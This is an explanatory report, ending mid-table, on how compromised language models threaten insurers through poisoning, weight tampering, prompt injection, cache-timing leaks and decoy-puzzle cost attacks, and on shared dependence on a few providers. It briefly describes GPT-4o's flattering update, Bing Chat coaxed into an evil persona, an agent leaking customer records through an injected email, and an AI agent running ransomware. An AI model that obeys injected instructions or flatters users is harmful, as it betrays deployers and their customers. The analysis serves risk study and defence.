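# Compromised language models as a cyber threat: attack routes, shared dependence and the missing claims history

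## What model compromise means, and how insurers measure cyber losses

Large language models are AI systems, trained on very large collections of text, that can write, answer questions and operate other software. The biggest serve as foundation models, general-purpose models that many products are built on. Few organisations can afford to train one, so most rent or download a model from its provider, the company that trained it. An organisation that uses the model in its own work or products is a deployer.

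A language model is compromised when an attacker gains control of it, corrupts, steals or disables it, or does any of these to a component it relies on. Security researchers study the problem because deployed models process text from strangers and often have credentials for company systems. Insurers also worry that if many policyholders depend on one model, a single attack could lead to many claims at once. They have almost no claims history for such events, so they have little record of past insured losses from which to estimate future ones. Much of the writing on the subject comes from firms that sell insurance, risk models or security products, so the source of a claim is relevant to how much weight it deserves.

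### One assistant and its parts

Suppose a furniture retailer gives its service staff an AI assistant. A customer emails to ask where her sofa is. The assistant reads the email, looks her up in the customer database, finds the delivery policy in a folder of company documents and drafts a reply. If the retailer also lets it issue refunds or rebook deliveries, the assistant is an agent, a model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.

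An attacker can target any of several parts of the system that produced that draft reply. The provider built the model from text called training data, and planting material in that data to shape the model's behaviour is called poisoning. Training produces the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. An attacker with access to the weights can copy the model or edit it into a different one that keeps the same name. The weights are stored as files in a model repository, either a provider's private store or a public site such as Hugging Face. Serving software loads them onto processors, takes requests from many users and sends back answers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists the repository, the running environment and the channel that delivers model updates as separate places where an attacker could corrupt a model already in use.

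The other parts are closer to the retailer. The instructions, or system prompt, set out the assistant's job and its limits. Retrieved documents are whatever the software fetches for the task, in this case the email, the customer's record and the delivery policy. Connectors are software that gives the model access to the mailbox and the database. Each one holds an access token, a digital key that the other system accepts in place of a password. A thief who steals the database token can get into the database without using the model.

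All these points make up the deployment's attack surface. *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), sorts them into five layers: the supply of the model, the serving software, the interface that takes requests and counts usage, the assembly of the text the model will read, and the output. The review singles out one weak boundary, the one between the retailer's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's email. All three reach the model as one sequence of word fragments, and the line between them "has no enforcement point in current models". An email can therefore carry text that the model follows as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

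An attacker may need very little access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by what they control. Some control part of the training data, the model's parameters, or documents or web pages the model will read, while others can only send it queries. Anyone who can write to the retailer controls some of the text its assistant reads.

### Three ways to deploy, and who can look inside

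The retailer can send each request to a model that the provider hosts, download a model and run it on its own machines, or buy customer-service software with a model already built in. In remarks to actuaries reported in Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Matthew Berninger, a cyber analyst at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared the first two options to going to a store and having the store deliver to your house, and said both carry risk. A hosted model can become unavailable, and a downloaded model can bring a flaw onto the retailer's own machines.

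| Part | Provider hosts the model | Deployer downloads the model | Vendor builds the model in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider controls; deployer cannot inspect | Original trainer controls; deployer sees what the trainer publishes | Provider controls; deployer cannot inspect |
| Weights and repository | Provider controls; deployer cannot inspect | Deployer holds a copy and can test or alter it | Provider or vendor controls; deployer cannot inspect |
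| Serving software | Provider controls; deployer sees answers and bills | Deployer controls and can inspect | Provider or vendor controls |
| Instructions | Deployer writes them | Deployer writes them | Vendor writes most; deployer may adjust settings |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer chooses the sources; outsiders write some of the text | Same as for a hosted model | Deployer supplies data; vendor's software selects from it |
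| Connectors and tokens | Deployer grants and can revoke | Deployer grants and can revoke | Vendor's software holds tokens; deployer can revoke them |

A retailer using a hosted model has to trust the provider about many things, including which model answered. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that rented out versions of Llama, Meta's downloadable model. At 11 of 31 access points, the answers differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The auditors could detect this only because the Llama weights are public and could be used for comparison. A customer of a closed model can at best compare today's answers with last month's. Some processors allow a stronger check, because they can run a model in a sealed mode and produce proof for an outsider of what they ran. This slows most queries by less than 7%, but a customer can neither switch it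 on nor verify it unless the provider cooperates.

If the retailer downloads the model instead, it can test the weights, freeze the version and cut the machine off from the internet, which helps explain why private deployments are common in finance, healthcare and government. But it also has to secure the serving software, and it can't be sure the weights are sound just because it has them. NIST calls robustness against a poisoned supply chain "a critical open problem".

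The retailer knows least about the model when it is built into a vendor's product. The vendor may rent the model from a provider or from one of the provider's resellers, and the retailer may not know whose model reads its email. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, covers a hybrid case, in which a third party's model is walled off inside the customer's own network. The paper adds that a compromise or degradation of the model is a risk to its customers whether or not it is walled off.

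### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists and insurers both sort harm to computer systems under these three headings. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023), a study for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives, defined a cyber peril as any deliberate or accidental act that damages one of the three for a firm's data or IT services. All three also apply to language models, with some odd results.

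Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who has no right to it. For a model, this covers the data it can read and its own weights and design, so the victim may be the deployer, the deployer's customers or the provider. Information can leak through the software that serves the model, which often stores its work on the opening words of a request and reuses it when another request begins the same way. This saves computation and makes the second answer start sooner. An attacker who shares the service can send guesses and time the replies. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent those words, so the retailer's prompts can leak without anyone breaking into its systems. An audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024, which Zhou and colleagues summarise, found such storage at 8 of them, and 7 of the 8 shared it across users.

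Integrity fails when the system serves the attacker's goals instead of its owner's. Suppose an intruder gets into the retailer's document folder and changes the bank details in the payment policy. The assistant keeps writing fluent, polite replies, but they now direct customers' money to the wrong account. No error message appears, and the staff who approve the drafts have come to trust them.

Availability fails when users can't get timely and consistent answers. The obvious case is an outage at the provider. Zhou and colleagues also describe an attack on reasoning models, which write out long hidden working before they answer. The attacker hides decoy puzzles in a page the model will retrieve. The model works through these too, so it gives the same answer but takes up to 46 times as long on one standard set of questions. Providers charge for hidden working, so the deployer pays for the extra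 working. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts "denial-of-wallet" attacks under availability for this reason.

Researchers have studied these failures unevenly. Of the 120 studies in the review by Zhou and colleagues, 44.2% concern whether the model behaves as it should. Only 13.3% concern availability and cost, the honesty of the service, or accountability. The gap matters to insurers because they pay for interrupted business as well as for stolen data.

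### Attack, mistake or tool

An attacker compromises the model itself by poisoning its training data, or by editing or copying its weights. If the attacker instead steals the token an assistant uses to connect to a database, the surrounding software is compromised, but the model still works as its provider trained it. The resulting loss is a familiar data breach. Prompt injection falls between these cases. The weights are intact and the connectors work as designed, but the attacker steers the model for as long as the hostile text remains in its context. It counts as model compromise because the attacker has gained control of the model, even if only for one conversation.

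An AI system can also cause losses by mistake, without being compromised. Air Canada paid damages to a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information, and the property company Zillow wrote off $304 million of homes that it had bought using a pricing algorithm (not a language model). Guy Carpenter lists both cases in a paper on cyber risk, though neither involved an attacker. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, would class them as capabilities failures, in which a system falls short of what its task requires. They distinguish these from misalignment, where a capable system pursues goals that conflict with its user's, and from misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm.

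Misuse includes most of what newspapers report as AI cyberattacks. A finance worker in Hong Kong reportedly paid out $25 million after fraudsters staged a video call with a fake chief financial officer. In Actuarial Review, Berninger gives the example of an attacker who used to manage 10 attacks a week and can now run 100. Both kinds of attacker can hit a company that has never deployed a model. Weil and colleagues therefore treat attacks on AI separately from attacks that use AI, but they note that the two can overlap, as when intruders break into a powerful system and then use it to do harm elsewhere.

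These distinctions affect who pays. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) compares the published terms of policies on sale. Cyber policies usually require a security breach or something like it before they pay, so they may not cover losses from a model that only performs badly. Those losses fit better under professional liability cover, which insures firms against claims over faulty services. Zhu also lists prompt injection among the causes of loss that can occur without a network breach, so even a plainly hostile attack may not meet a cyber policy's conditions for payment.

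### From one firm's loss to a portfolio

For a single firm, insurers begin with two quantities. Frequency is the number of loss events to expect in a year, and severity is the cost of one event. Multiplied together they give the expected annual loss:

expected annual loss = frequency × average severity

As an invented example, if 2 in 100 retailers like this one suffered an incident each year, at an average cost of $400,000, the expected loss would be 0.02 × $400,000, or $8,000 a year. The premium has to cover that sum, plus expenses and a margin for bad years.

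An insurer can learn little from an average about how bad a bad year could be. Actuaries usually address this, as Pain describes, by using past losses to estimate one probability distribution for the number of events and another for the cost of each. They then combine the two, often by simulation. A computer draws a number of events for an imaginary year, draws a cost for each, adds up the costs and repeats this many times. The insurer can use the spread of yearly totals to find, for example, the loss that has a 0.5% chance of being met or exceeded in any given year (a one-in-200-year loss), and compare it with the loss it can bear.

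Deploying a model can change both inputs. Zhu argues that how much autonomy the model has should be among the main variables in the price, because it affects how often claims arise and how large they are. An assistant that only drafts replies is a modest risk, but the same model with authority to issue refunds can lose money directly, and many times before anyone checks.

Insurance works because an insurer holds many policies. With 100 policies and a 2% yearly chance of a claim on each, the insurer expects 2 claims, but the actual number typically differs from that by about 1.4, or 70% of the expected number. With 10,000 policies, it expects 200 claims, and the typical difference is about 14, or 7%. This pooling makes the total loss predictable enough to price, even though each firm's loss is still a matter of luck.

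The arithmetic assumes that one firm's bad luck says little about another's. Suppose each of *n* policies has a loss with standard deviation σ, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average, and that any two losses have correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear link between them and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is then

σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

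As the insurer sells more policies, this shrinks towards zero if ρ is 0, but never falls below σ√ρ if ρ is above 0. Zhu sees this problem with AI agents because many insured firms depend on the same model providers, cloud platforms and connectors.

For a portfolio, the insurer needs a third quantity, the footprint, which is the number of firms that one event reaches. Pain reproduces a grid that sorts events by how far they spread within a firm and across firms. A hardware fault tends to stay on one machine. A malicious insider can wreck one company's whole network but seldom affects another's. Phishing may catch only a few people in each firm but reach many firms, and self-spreading malware does widespread damage both within firms and across them. A stolen connector token at the retailer resembles the insider, while a corrupted model at a large provider is closer to the malware, at least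 until someone shows how much damage it would do inside each firm.

A wide footprint doesn't guarantee a large loss. The 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malware in an update to widely used network software, may have reached 18,000 companies. Pain gives an estimate of only $90 million for the insured losses, or about $5,000 per company. The intruders were there to spy, and most victims kept working. In the Actuarial Review account, Rich McCauley, who advises on catastrophe models at Guy Carpenter, asked both how broad AI's footprint is and how much of each firm's revenue an event would affect.

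### How many firms use language models

A failure at a provider can affect only the firms that use its models, directly or through a vendor. Official statistics give a rough idea of how many firms use such models, although most of the sector figures count AI of every kind. The American figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the Canadian figures from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), and the British figures from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS).

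| Country, 2026 | What counts as use | All firms surveyed | Sectors with high use | Sectors with low use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to 3 May | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 19.8% | Information 39.7%; finance and insurance 33.9% | Retail, about 14% |
| Canada, April to May | AI in producing goods or services, past 12 months | 19.2% | Information and culture 42.3%; finance and insurance 40.4%; professional services 32.4% | Agriculture 4.5%; construction 9.2% |
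| United Kingdom, June | At least one AI technology, firms with 10 or more staff | 35% | Information and communication 58% | Construction 13% |

The rows aren't comparable. The British figure leaves out the smallest firms, and the U.S. Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it widened the question. But the order of the sectors is much the same everywhere.

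The ONS found that 18% of British firms with 10 or more staff used language models in June 2026, more than used any other type of AI. Statistics Canada found that 24.8% of firms that use AI use language models, as do 38.8% of those in finance, which works out to roughly 5% of all Canadian businesses and 16% of financial ones. Both estimates are probably too low, because respondents could report chatbots and text analysis separately, and many of those products now contain a language model. In the European Union, 11.8% of firms with 10 or more staff used AI to analyse written language in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

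Counting each firm once also understates the exposure, because large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, puts AI use at 18% of American firms around the turn of the year, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The rate is 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, whose losses would also cost an insurer most.

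Only 10% of the British firms that use AI told the ONS that they use it extensively, which for now limits what an outage could cost most of them. But 55% of British workers say they use AI for work or education, well above the share of firms that report any use. Some of these workers are presumably pasting company email into tools their employer has never approved, and an insurer that relies on the employer's questionnaire answers won't know about it.

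## The view that shared models create a new kind of catastrophe

Some brokers, risk modellers and researchers think that firms' shared dependence on a few models makes AI a new source of catastrophe for insurers. They describe different events, including an intruder at a model provider, a bad update, a court ruling, and AI agents that trigger one another. Only some of these involve model compromise, but in each case a single cause leads to many losses.

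### Four routes from one event to many losses

Guy Carpenter published an early version of the argument in August 2024, a few weeks after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company described four ways AI could turn one event into losses at many insured firms.

The simplest route is through the vendor. When many firms send their requests to one vendor's model, an attacker who alters the model or takes it offline affects all of them at the same time. Guy Carpenter calls the vendor a single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure harms everyone who depends on it. Its examples are ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, and a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a software library that many developers use to build models, which led to at least 2,300 malicious downloads. These events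 were small, but a similar attack on a more widely used component would reach far more firms.

Deployed models also give attackers a new way to attack companies. In jailbreaking, an attacker uses inputs that push a model outside its intended limits. Guy Carpenter warns that this can expose data, make the system unavailable or let attackers into the company's network. A weakness in one company's setup affects only that company, but an attacker who finds wording that exploits a weakness in the model itself can try it on every company that uses the model. A flaw in the software around the model can have the same effect. For example, one in an open-source library exposed information from other users' ChatGPT conversations.

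The third route is pooled data. Companies give AI vendors sensitive data to train or adapt models. Vendors want as much of it as they can get because more data tends to make a better product, which attracts more customers, who bring more data. A thief who gets into one vendor's store can take data from many companies. Guy Carpenter cites Snowflake, a data storage company, where a breach that began in April 2024 affected about 200 customers and millions of users. It also cites Microsoft's AI researchers, who exposed 38 terabytes of private data through a misconfiguration. Neither case involved tampering with a model, so this route is mostly an older kind of risk that AI makes larger.

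Finally, companies are using AI in their own defences. Security software needs high privileges, and some products can now quarantine machines, cut off network access and reset passwords without human approval. This helps against ransomware gangs, which move quickly. But if thousands of companies run the same product and its model misclassifies a harmless file as an attack, it could shut down machines at all of them within minutes. An attacker who controlled the model could do this on purpose, without having to break into each company. Guy Carpenter found no evidence that AI played a part in the CrowdStrike failure, and used the failure only to show what privileged software can do when it goes wrong. It also mentions a Microsoft outage in July 2024, which began with an attack and which Microsoft's own response may have made worse.

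Guy Carpenter's conclusion is milder than the list suggests. The company calls the added risk "neither intractable nor immeasurable" and tells insurers to treat AI as a chance to grow. It is a broker that arranges reinsurance (cover that insurers buy against their own large losses), so it has a commercial reason to describe the risk as both serious and insurable.

### Shared components, shared triggers and interacting agents

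*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes losses on many policies at once. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, and the many co-authors include staff of insurers, universities and AI companies. The paper groups the sources of accumulation risk under three headings.

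Single points of failure include the few foundation model providers, the three cloud companies that supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents, and the makers of popular applications. For example, researchers found a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have leaked customer records. A component can also fail its users without breaking down. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows how quickly one change to a model reaches everyone who uses it. Someone who secretly gained the ability to alter a provider's model would have the same reach.

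Trout and colleagues use "correlation" to mean that the same outside trigger harms separate deployments together, even if they have no common supplier. Attackers might poison data that every developer trains on, or find a jailbreak that works on models from different companies. They might write a prompt injection that copies itself from one agent to the next, or exploit the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to other software. If a retailer split its work between two providers, one attack could still affect both providers' models. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has persisted or caused a major loss.

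Trout and colleagues' last heading, systemic risk, covers losses that come from agents reacting to one another. If rival retailers let agents set their prices, and each agent responds to a competitor's cut with a deeper one, the retailers could end up selling below cost even if every agent is working as designed. Trout and colleagues compare such loops to bank runs and to stock market crashes set off by trading programs. Their real examples are much smaller. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again.

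*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published in September 2026, describes several similar mechanisms. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they include:

- **Universal attacks**, which exploit the same weakness in many AI systems at once.
- **Common model dependency**, where a failure at a company that supplies models, cloud computing or other infrastructure spreads to all its customers.
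- **AI as a force multiplier**, where AI strengthens existing attacks, for example by writing better phishing emails or finding software flaws faster.
- **Legal shock**, where a ruling or enforcement action exposes many companies to claims over something they were all already doing.

Trout and colleagues also list legal changes under correlation. But a court ruling can cause losses even when no model has been compromised, and an attacker can use AI to write phishing emails without compromising anyone's model. The case about compromised models rests mainly on universal attacks and common dependency. Romanosky co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

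A study published by the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, makes a similar distinction. According to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, the study warns that a few AI providers can become single points of failure, and separately that widespread use of similar models can expose firms to the same losses. Unlike most who warn of these risks, the board doesn't sell insurance or security products.

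Companies have shared software for decades, but Trout and colleagues argue that agents create a new risk because they combine the weaknesses of people and of software. Employees fall for phishing, but they differ from one another, so a fraudster has to fool them separately. Trout and colleagues write that their psychologies "aren't all 'updated' and deployed simultaneously". Copies of a model are much more alike, so wording that deceives one will often deceive the rest. Ordinary business software is also identical everywhere, but it usually does a limited job in a predictable way, while an agent accepts open-ended requests and may have permission to move money.

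CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, also warns against treating AI as nothing new. Its *Machine State of Mind* compares this to an insurer grouping cars and aeroplanes together because both are transport. The comparison is a reason to look for differences, but it doesn't show that they are large.

### One large loss, or a thousand at once

Kevin Kalinich, who works on cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, he said they could not absorb an upstream failure that produces a thousand losses at once, a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* puts the number at 1,000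 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

Losses that happen together are more expensive to insure than independent losses with the same expected cost, as an invented example shows. An insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 2% chance a year of losing $400,000, so it expects 20 claims a year, costing $8 million. If the losses are independent, it will receive more than 32 claims, or about $13 million, in fewer than one year in 200. If the 2% is instead the chance that someone compromises a model all the retailers use, and all 1,000 then claim, the expected cost is still $8 million a year. But on average the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and owes $400 million in the other. To survive that year, it would have to hold about 30 times as much money as it would if the losses were independent, and its customers would have to pay the cost of holding it.

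The total in this example is no bigger than the single loss that Kalinich thinks the industry can take, although it could ruin an insurer that held all 1,000 policies. But a thousand losses of $400 million each would total $400 billion, so his argument depends on both how many firms are hit and how much each one loses.

Trout and colleagues, including Kalinich, take the argument further. Insurers normally become safer by selling more policies, but if one event can cost more than everything else in the portfolio, each new policy that shares the dependence may add more to the cost of that event than its premium brings in. They also worry that insurers might withdraw cover after such an event, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That withdrawal stalled construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. In their worst case, an AI disaster with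 about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers stop covering AI. This scenario involves several uncertain steps, and it needn't begin with a compromised model.

Kalinich has also applied this reasoning beyond cyberattacks. In comments reported by Reinsurance News, he said that insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools" and that AI could undermine them through job losses, market volatility and a wave of liability claims.

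### How a model failure differs from a hurricane

Insurers already cover events that hit thousands of customers together, such as hurricanes, pandemics and power cuts. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can't treat a failed foundation model in the same way, because ordinary reinsurance relies on two features of these events. First, the trigger comes from outside and is easy to identify, as when a weather agency names a storm or a health authority declares a pandemic. Second, the damage grows with something measurable, such as wind speed. A reinsurer can therefore write a contract about a named storm, and modellers can estimate the losses from its strength and path.

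A foundation model might start giving false answers to one kind of question after an update. Researchers might disclose a flaw in the software that serves it, or a regulator might order it off the market. Leung and colleagues argue that any of these would affect every firm using the model at the same time, with "no exogenous trigger and no obvious severity scale". Suppose an attacker corrupts a model in March, retailers' assistants begin sending out wrong bank details in April, and the provider notices in June. Insurers would have no measure like a storm's wind speed to help them decide when the event began, which misdirected payments belonged to it and which were ordinary mistakes.

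The point about triggers fits a bad update better than an attack, because an attacker is an outside cause, just as a storm is. In both cases, insurers would lack an agreed public sign that the event had started and a record of whom it had reached.

Hurricanes are also limited by geography, so a reinsurer can balance its exposure to storms in Florida with policies in Europe. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re expects flaws in widely used models to cause related losses across industries and countries, and to spread quickly. Spreading policies around the world gives little protection if the policyholders all use one model. In Intelligent Insurer's *What insurers must understand before underwriting the next AI-driven catastrophe*, the security company Check Point compares this risk to a financial market crash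 as well as to natural disasters.

### What has to be true

For a compromised model to cause a catastrophe of this kind, four things have to be true:

1. **Someone can compromise the component.** An attacker has to be able to poison the training data, alter the model or its updates, corrupt the software around it, or find an input that works wherever the model is in use.
2. **The compromise passes downstream.** Deployers add their own instructions and filters, and some train the model further. The harmful behaviour has to survive all this and still affect what the model writes or does.
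3. **Many insured firms depend on the same component.** They may do so directly or through a vendor, and may not know it.
4. **They cannot switch in time.** CyberCube's *What AI means for insurance risk* warns that an outage, a suspended model or a sudden change in access could disrupt a business as a cyber incident does. With a corrupted model the difficulty is different, because a firm has no reason to switch until someone notices that the answers are wrong.

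All four conditions have to hold for the same component. An attacker might easily plant a malicious model on a public site, but few large companies would download it there. A leading provider's model has many users but may be much harder for an attacker to reach. The firms also have to lose a lot of money. Leung and colleagues consider the SolarWinds attack the closest precedent for an upstream AI failure, and it cost insurers little relative to its reach.

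## The view that this is ordinary cyber risk with new entry points

Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, written with CyberCube in November 2024, is calmer than the firm's August 2024 paper on how AI could cause many losses at once. It treats AI mainly as something that makes existing attacks faster and cheaper. On this view, an attacker who gets in through a company's AI assistant has used a new entry point, but the rest of the attack is familiar, so insurers can keep their models and policies and change some of the numbers in them.

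### AI as a multiplier of existing attacks

In their 2024 analysis, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube use the kill chain, a list of the steps in a cyberattack popularised by the defence company Lockheed Martin. An attacker researches a victim, prepares malware, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs the malware, gains high-level access, and then steals or locks data. CyberCube adds a final stage, in which the attacker collects a ransom or sells the data. The two companies search these stages for uses of AI that someone has already demonstrated, and work out how each would change the frequency, footprint or severity of attacks.

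Before a break-in, language models can write better phishing emails and find weaknesses faster. A gang can then reach more companies for the same money, and some campaigns that used to be too small for a catastrophe model become big enough to include. After a break-in, AI can help the attacker move between machines and avoid detection, which exposes more records at each company and gives the attacker more time inside the network. Guy Carpenter thinks this "dwell time" may affect the size of many losses more than any other factor.

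None of this changes the structure of the calculation:

expected annual loss = events per year × firms hit per event × average loss per firm

If AI raised each of the three by 20%, the expected loss would rise by about 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is roughly 1.73. The 20% is invented, because Guy Carpenter and CyberCube gave only the direction of each change.

They also imagined how two past attacks would have gone with AI. One was the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which intruders found unprotected passwords and used them to enter 48 databases. They ran 9,000 queries, but only 265 returned personal information. A language model could have found the passwords sooner and aimed the queries better. The theft ended after Equifax renewed a lapsed security certificate, which let staff see the outgoing traffic and notice a problem almost at once. AI might have disguised that traffic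 as normal business.

The other case is Ryuk, ransomware behind demands of up to $12.5 million in 2018 and 2019. With AI, it could have kept rewriting its own code to get past security software. Malware that contacts an outside model for new code is easier to detect, but an attacker could avoid this by using a model that the victim already runs on its own network. Guy Carpenter therefore tells companies to secure their internal models, even though most of the paper is about AI as an attacker's tool. Both cases are thought experiments, so an insurer can't use them to estimate how often AI would make the difference.

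Defenders have AI too, and Guy Carpenter expects them to have the advantage, other things being equal. Security companies can train their models on data from inside their customers' networks, while attackers see only the outward-facing systems. But some firms lack the money or the interest to use these tools, so Guy Carpenter predicts wider variation between firms that use AI in their defences and firms that don't, even within the same industry and size.

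If AI lowers some firms' losses and raises others', an insurer's prices could stop matching its customers' risks even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose two similar retailers each have an expected loss of $8,000 a year. AI helps one cut its expected loss to $4,000, while the other's rises to $12,000. An insurer that prices only by size and industry would still charge both $8,000 plus expenses. The well-defended retailer would be paying more than twice its expected loss and would have a good reason to leave. If it left, the $8,000 collected for losses would be too little to cover the remaining retailer's expected loss.

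In *Generative AI* (2024), the London insurance market Lloyd's also expected AI to add more to ordinary losses than to catastrophes. Most criminals want to stay hidden and contain their attacks, and Lloyd's thinks most cyber catastrophes happen when those efforts fail. AI could help criminals target their attacks more precisely. Lloyd's expected small losses to grow for a year or two and then level off as defences caught up, with a moderate rise in catastrophes. It treated attacks by states separately, since some of those are meant to cause indiscriminate damage. But Lloyd's assumed that AI would improve gradually, and it has improved much faster. CyberCube now says the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw is falling from months to hours.

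In *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (March 2026), Guy Carpenter still held that existing cyber models are flexible enough to take in new technologies and scenarios. It said that, for policies that expressly cover cyber losses, AI will speed up attackers within the scenarios insurers already model, both the everyday losses and the large shared ones. Better defences will offset at least some of this, so the overall effect is uncertain. On this view, AI could still raise expected losses a lot without insurers needing a new kind of model.

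Two attacks from 2026 fit this account well. In January and February, a criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in at least 55 countries. CyberCube describes the attacker as unsophisticated and notes that the break-ins exploited no flaw in the firewalls. AI helped the attacker find devices with exposed controls, weak passwords and no second login check, which is a standard control. In July, an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack known as JadePuffer from start to finish, stealing passwords, moving through the network and encrypting a database. It got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Using an agent for the whole attack was new, but each step is on the Lockheed Martin list.

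The advice for protecting a company's own models is also familiar. *AI Advancements Are Reshaping Cyber Insurance Coverage*, a blog post by Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, tells businesses to give a model only the data it needs, as they should with an employee. It also suggests software that inspects each request before it reaches the model. The familiarity of these controls doesn't show how well they work against prompt injection.

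### CyberCube's four-part test

By 2026 the two companies behind the 2024 framework no longer agreed on how widely it applied. In April, Insurance Times (2026) reported CyberCube's view that insurers were treating AI as a risk multiplier rather than as a distinct class of risk. In September CyberCube set out a way to check this, which describes every large cyber event by four components: the threat actor, the techniques, the single point of failure that spreads the losses, and the impacts. AI can be any of these components, and CyberCube considers how well each of these roles fits cyber insurance.

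AI as a technique fits easily within ordinary cyber risk. Prompt injection is a new route to a data breach or a security failure, and a deepfake is a more convincing version of an old fraud. CyberCube says cyber and crime policies generally still cover the resulting losses.

AI as a single point of failure also mostly fits this view. An outage at a model provider such as Anthropic resembles a cloud outage, and a flawed model version resembles a bad software update. But the exposure is hard to measure. An insurer that scans a company's systems from outside may learn that the company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but can't easily tell whether Claude is drafting advertisements or approving payments. The insurer would also want to know which connectors the company allows, and whether AI helps its staff or has replaced them. The company can answer a questionnaire, but its answers may soon be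 out of date. CyberCube would prefer more frequent observation from inside the company, with the company's consent. CyberCube sells risk data, so it would probably benefit from this.

How much a failure would cost is also in dispute. According to Actuarial Review, McCauley told an actuaries' meeting in 2025 that CyberCube and its rival Cyence both thought AI was not yet used widely or deeply enough to count as a single point of failure in their models. In 2026 Guy Carpenter still thought companies used AI mainly for insight, efficiency or competitive advantage, and that interruptions to these uses need not cause large shared losses. But CyberCube now puts AI providers among the most systemic sources of AI risk. This disagreement doesn't affect whether the event belongs in a cyber model, since a modeller can include a provider outage and assign it a small loss.

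Cyber models fit less well when AI is the actor, because they were built around people who attack networks. An AI agent can behave more like an employee or an outside contractor, with real duties and permission to carry them out. It might make a payment because someone gave it false information, or because its owner gave it too much freedom. Calling the agent a new kind of attacker leaves out its useful work, which will cause many of the losses.

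AI also causes losses outside cyber insurance. Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report worth about A$440,000 after GPT-4o invented some of its citations. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that AI used in hiring discriminated by age. Losses like these belong under professional liability or employment cover. CyberCube adds that a company may be able to claim on several liability policies if its AI harms customers, but may have no cover if the AI harms only the company.

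But nobody had compromised a model in either case. CyberCube sorts AI losses into six families and puts poisoning, prompt injection and the compromise of a foundation model in those it labels as AI's effects on cyber and crime. Its case for a new framework therefore rests largely on mistakes, lawsuits and physical accidents. A hijacked agent doesn't fit neatly into either group, because an attacker is behind the loss but the agent does the damage using its own permissions.

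### A leaked customer list under an ordinary policy

Suppose someone emails the furniture retailer instructions for its assistant, and the assistant replies with the names, addresses and orders of thousands of other customers. Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* compares a similar case with an older kind, in which an intruder takes customer data through unpatched software. Coalition places both under the part of its policy that pays for responding to a breach.

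The retailer's insurer might first ask whether this was unauthorised access. The attacker never logged in, anyone may email the retailer, and the assistant had permission to read the database. But nobody gave the attacker permission to use the assistant to get at other people's records. Leung and colleagues use this question as an example of a grey area. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises policyholders, thinks prompt injection that discloses private information should trigger typical cyber cover. Reed Smith, another such firm, warns that autonomous attacks raise a related problem because most cyber policies refer to unauthorised access by a person.

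The retailer may not need to win this argument, because many policies have more than one trigger. Two published examples are PLF's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* (2026), for law firms in Oregon, and Chubb's sample policy for small businesses (2019), which predates ChatGPT by more than three years.

| Cost | What triggers cover under PLF's wording | What triggers cover under Chubb's wording |
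|---|---|---|
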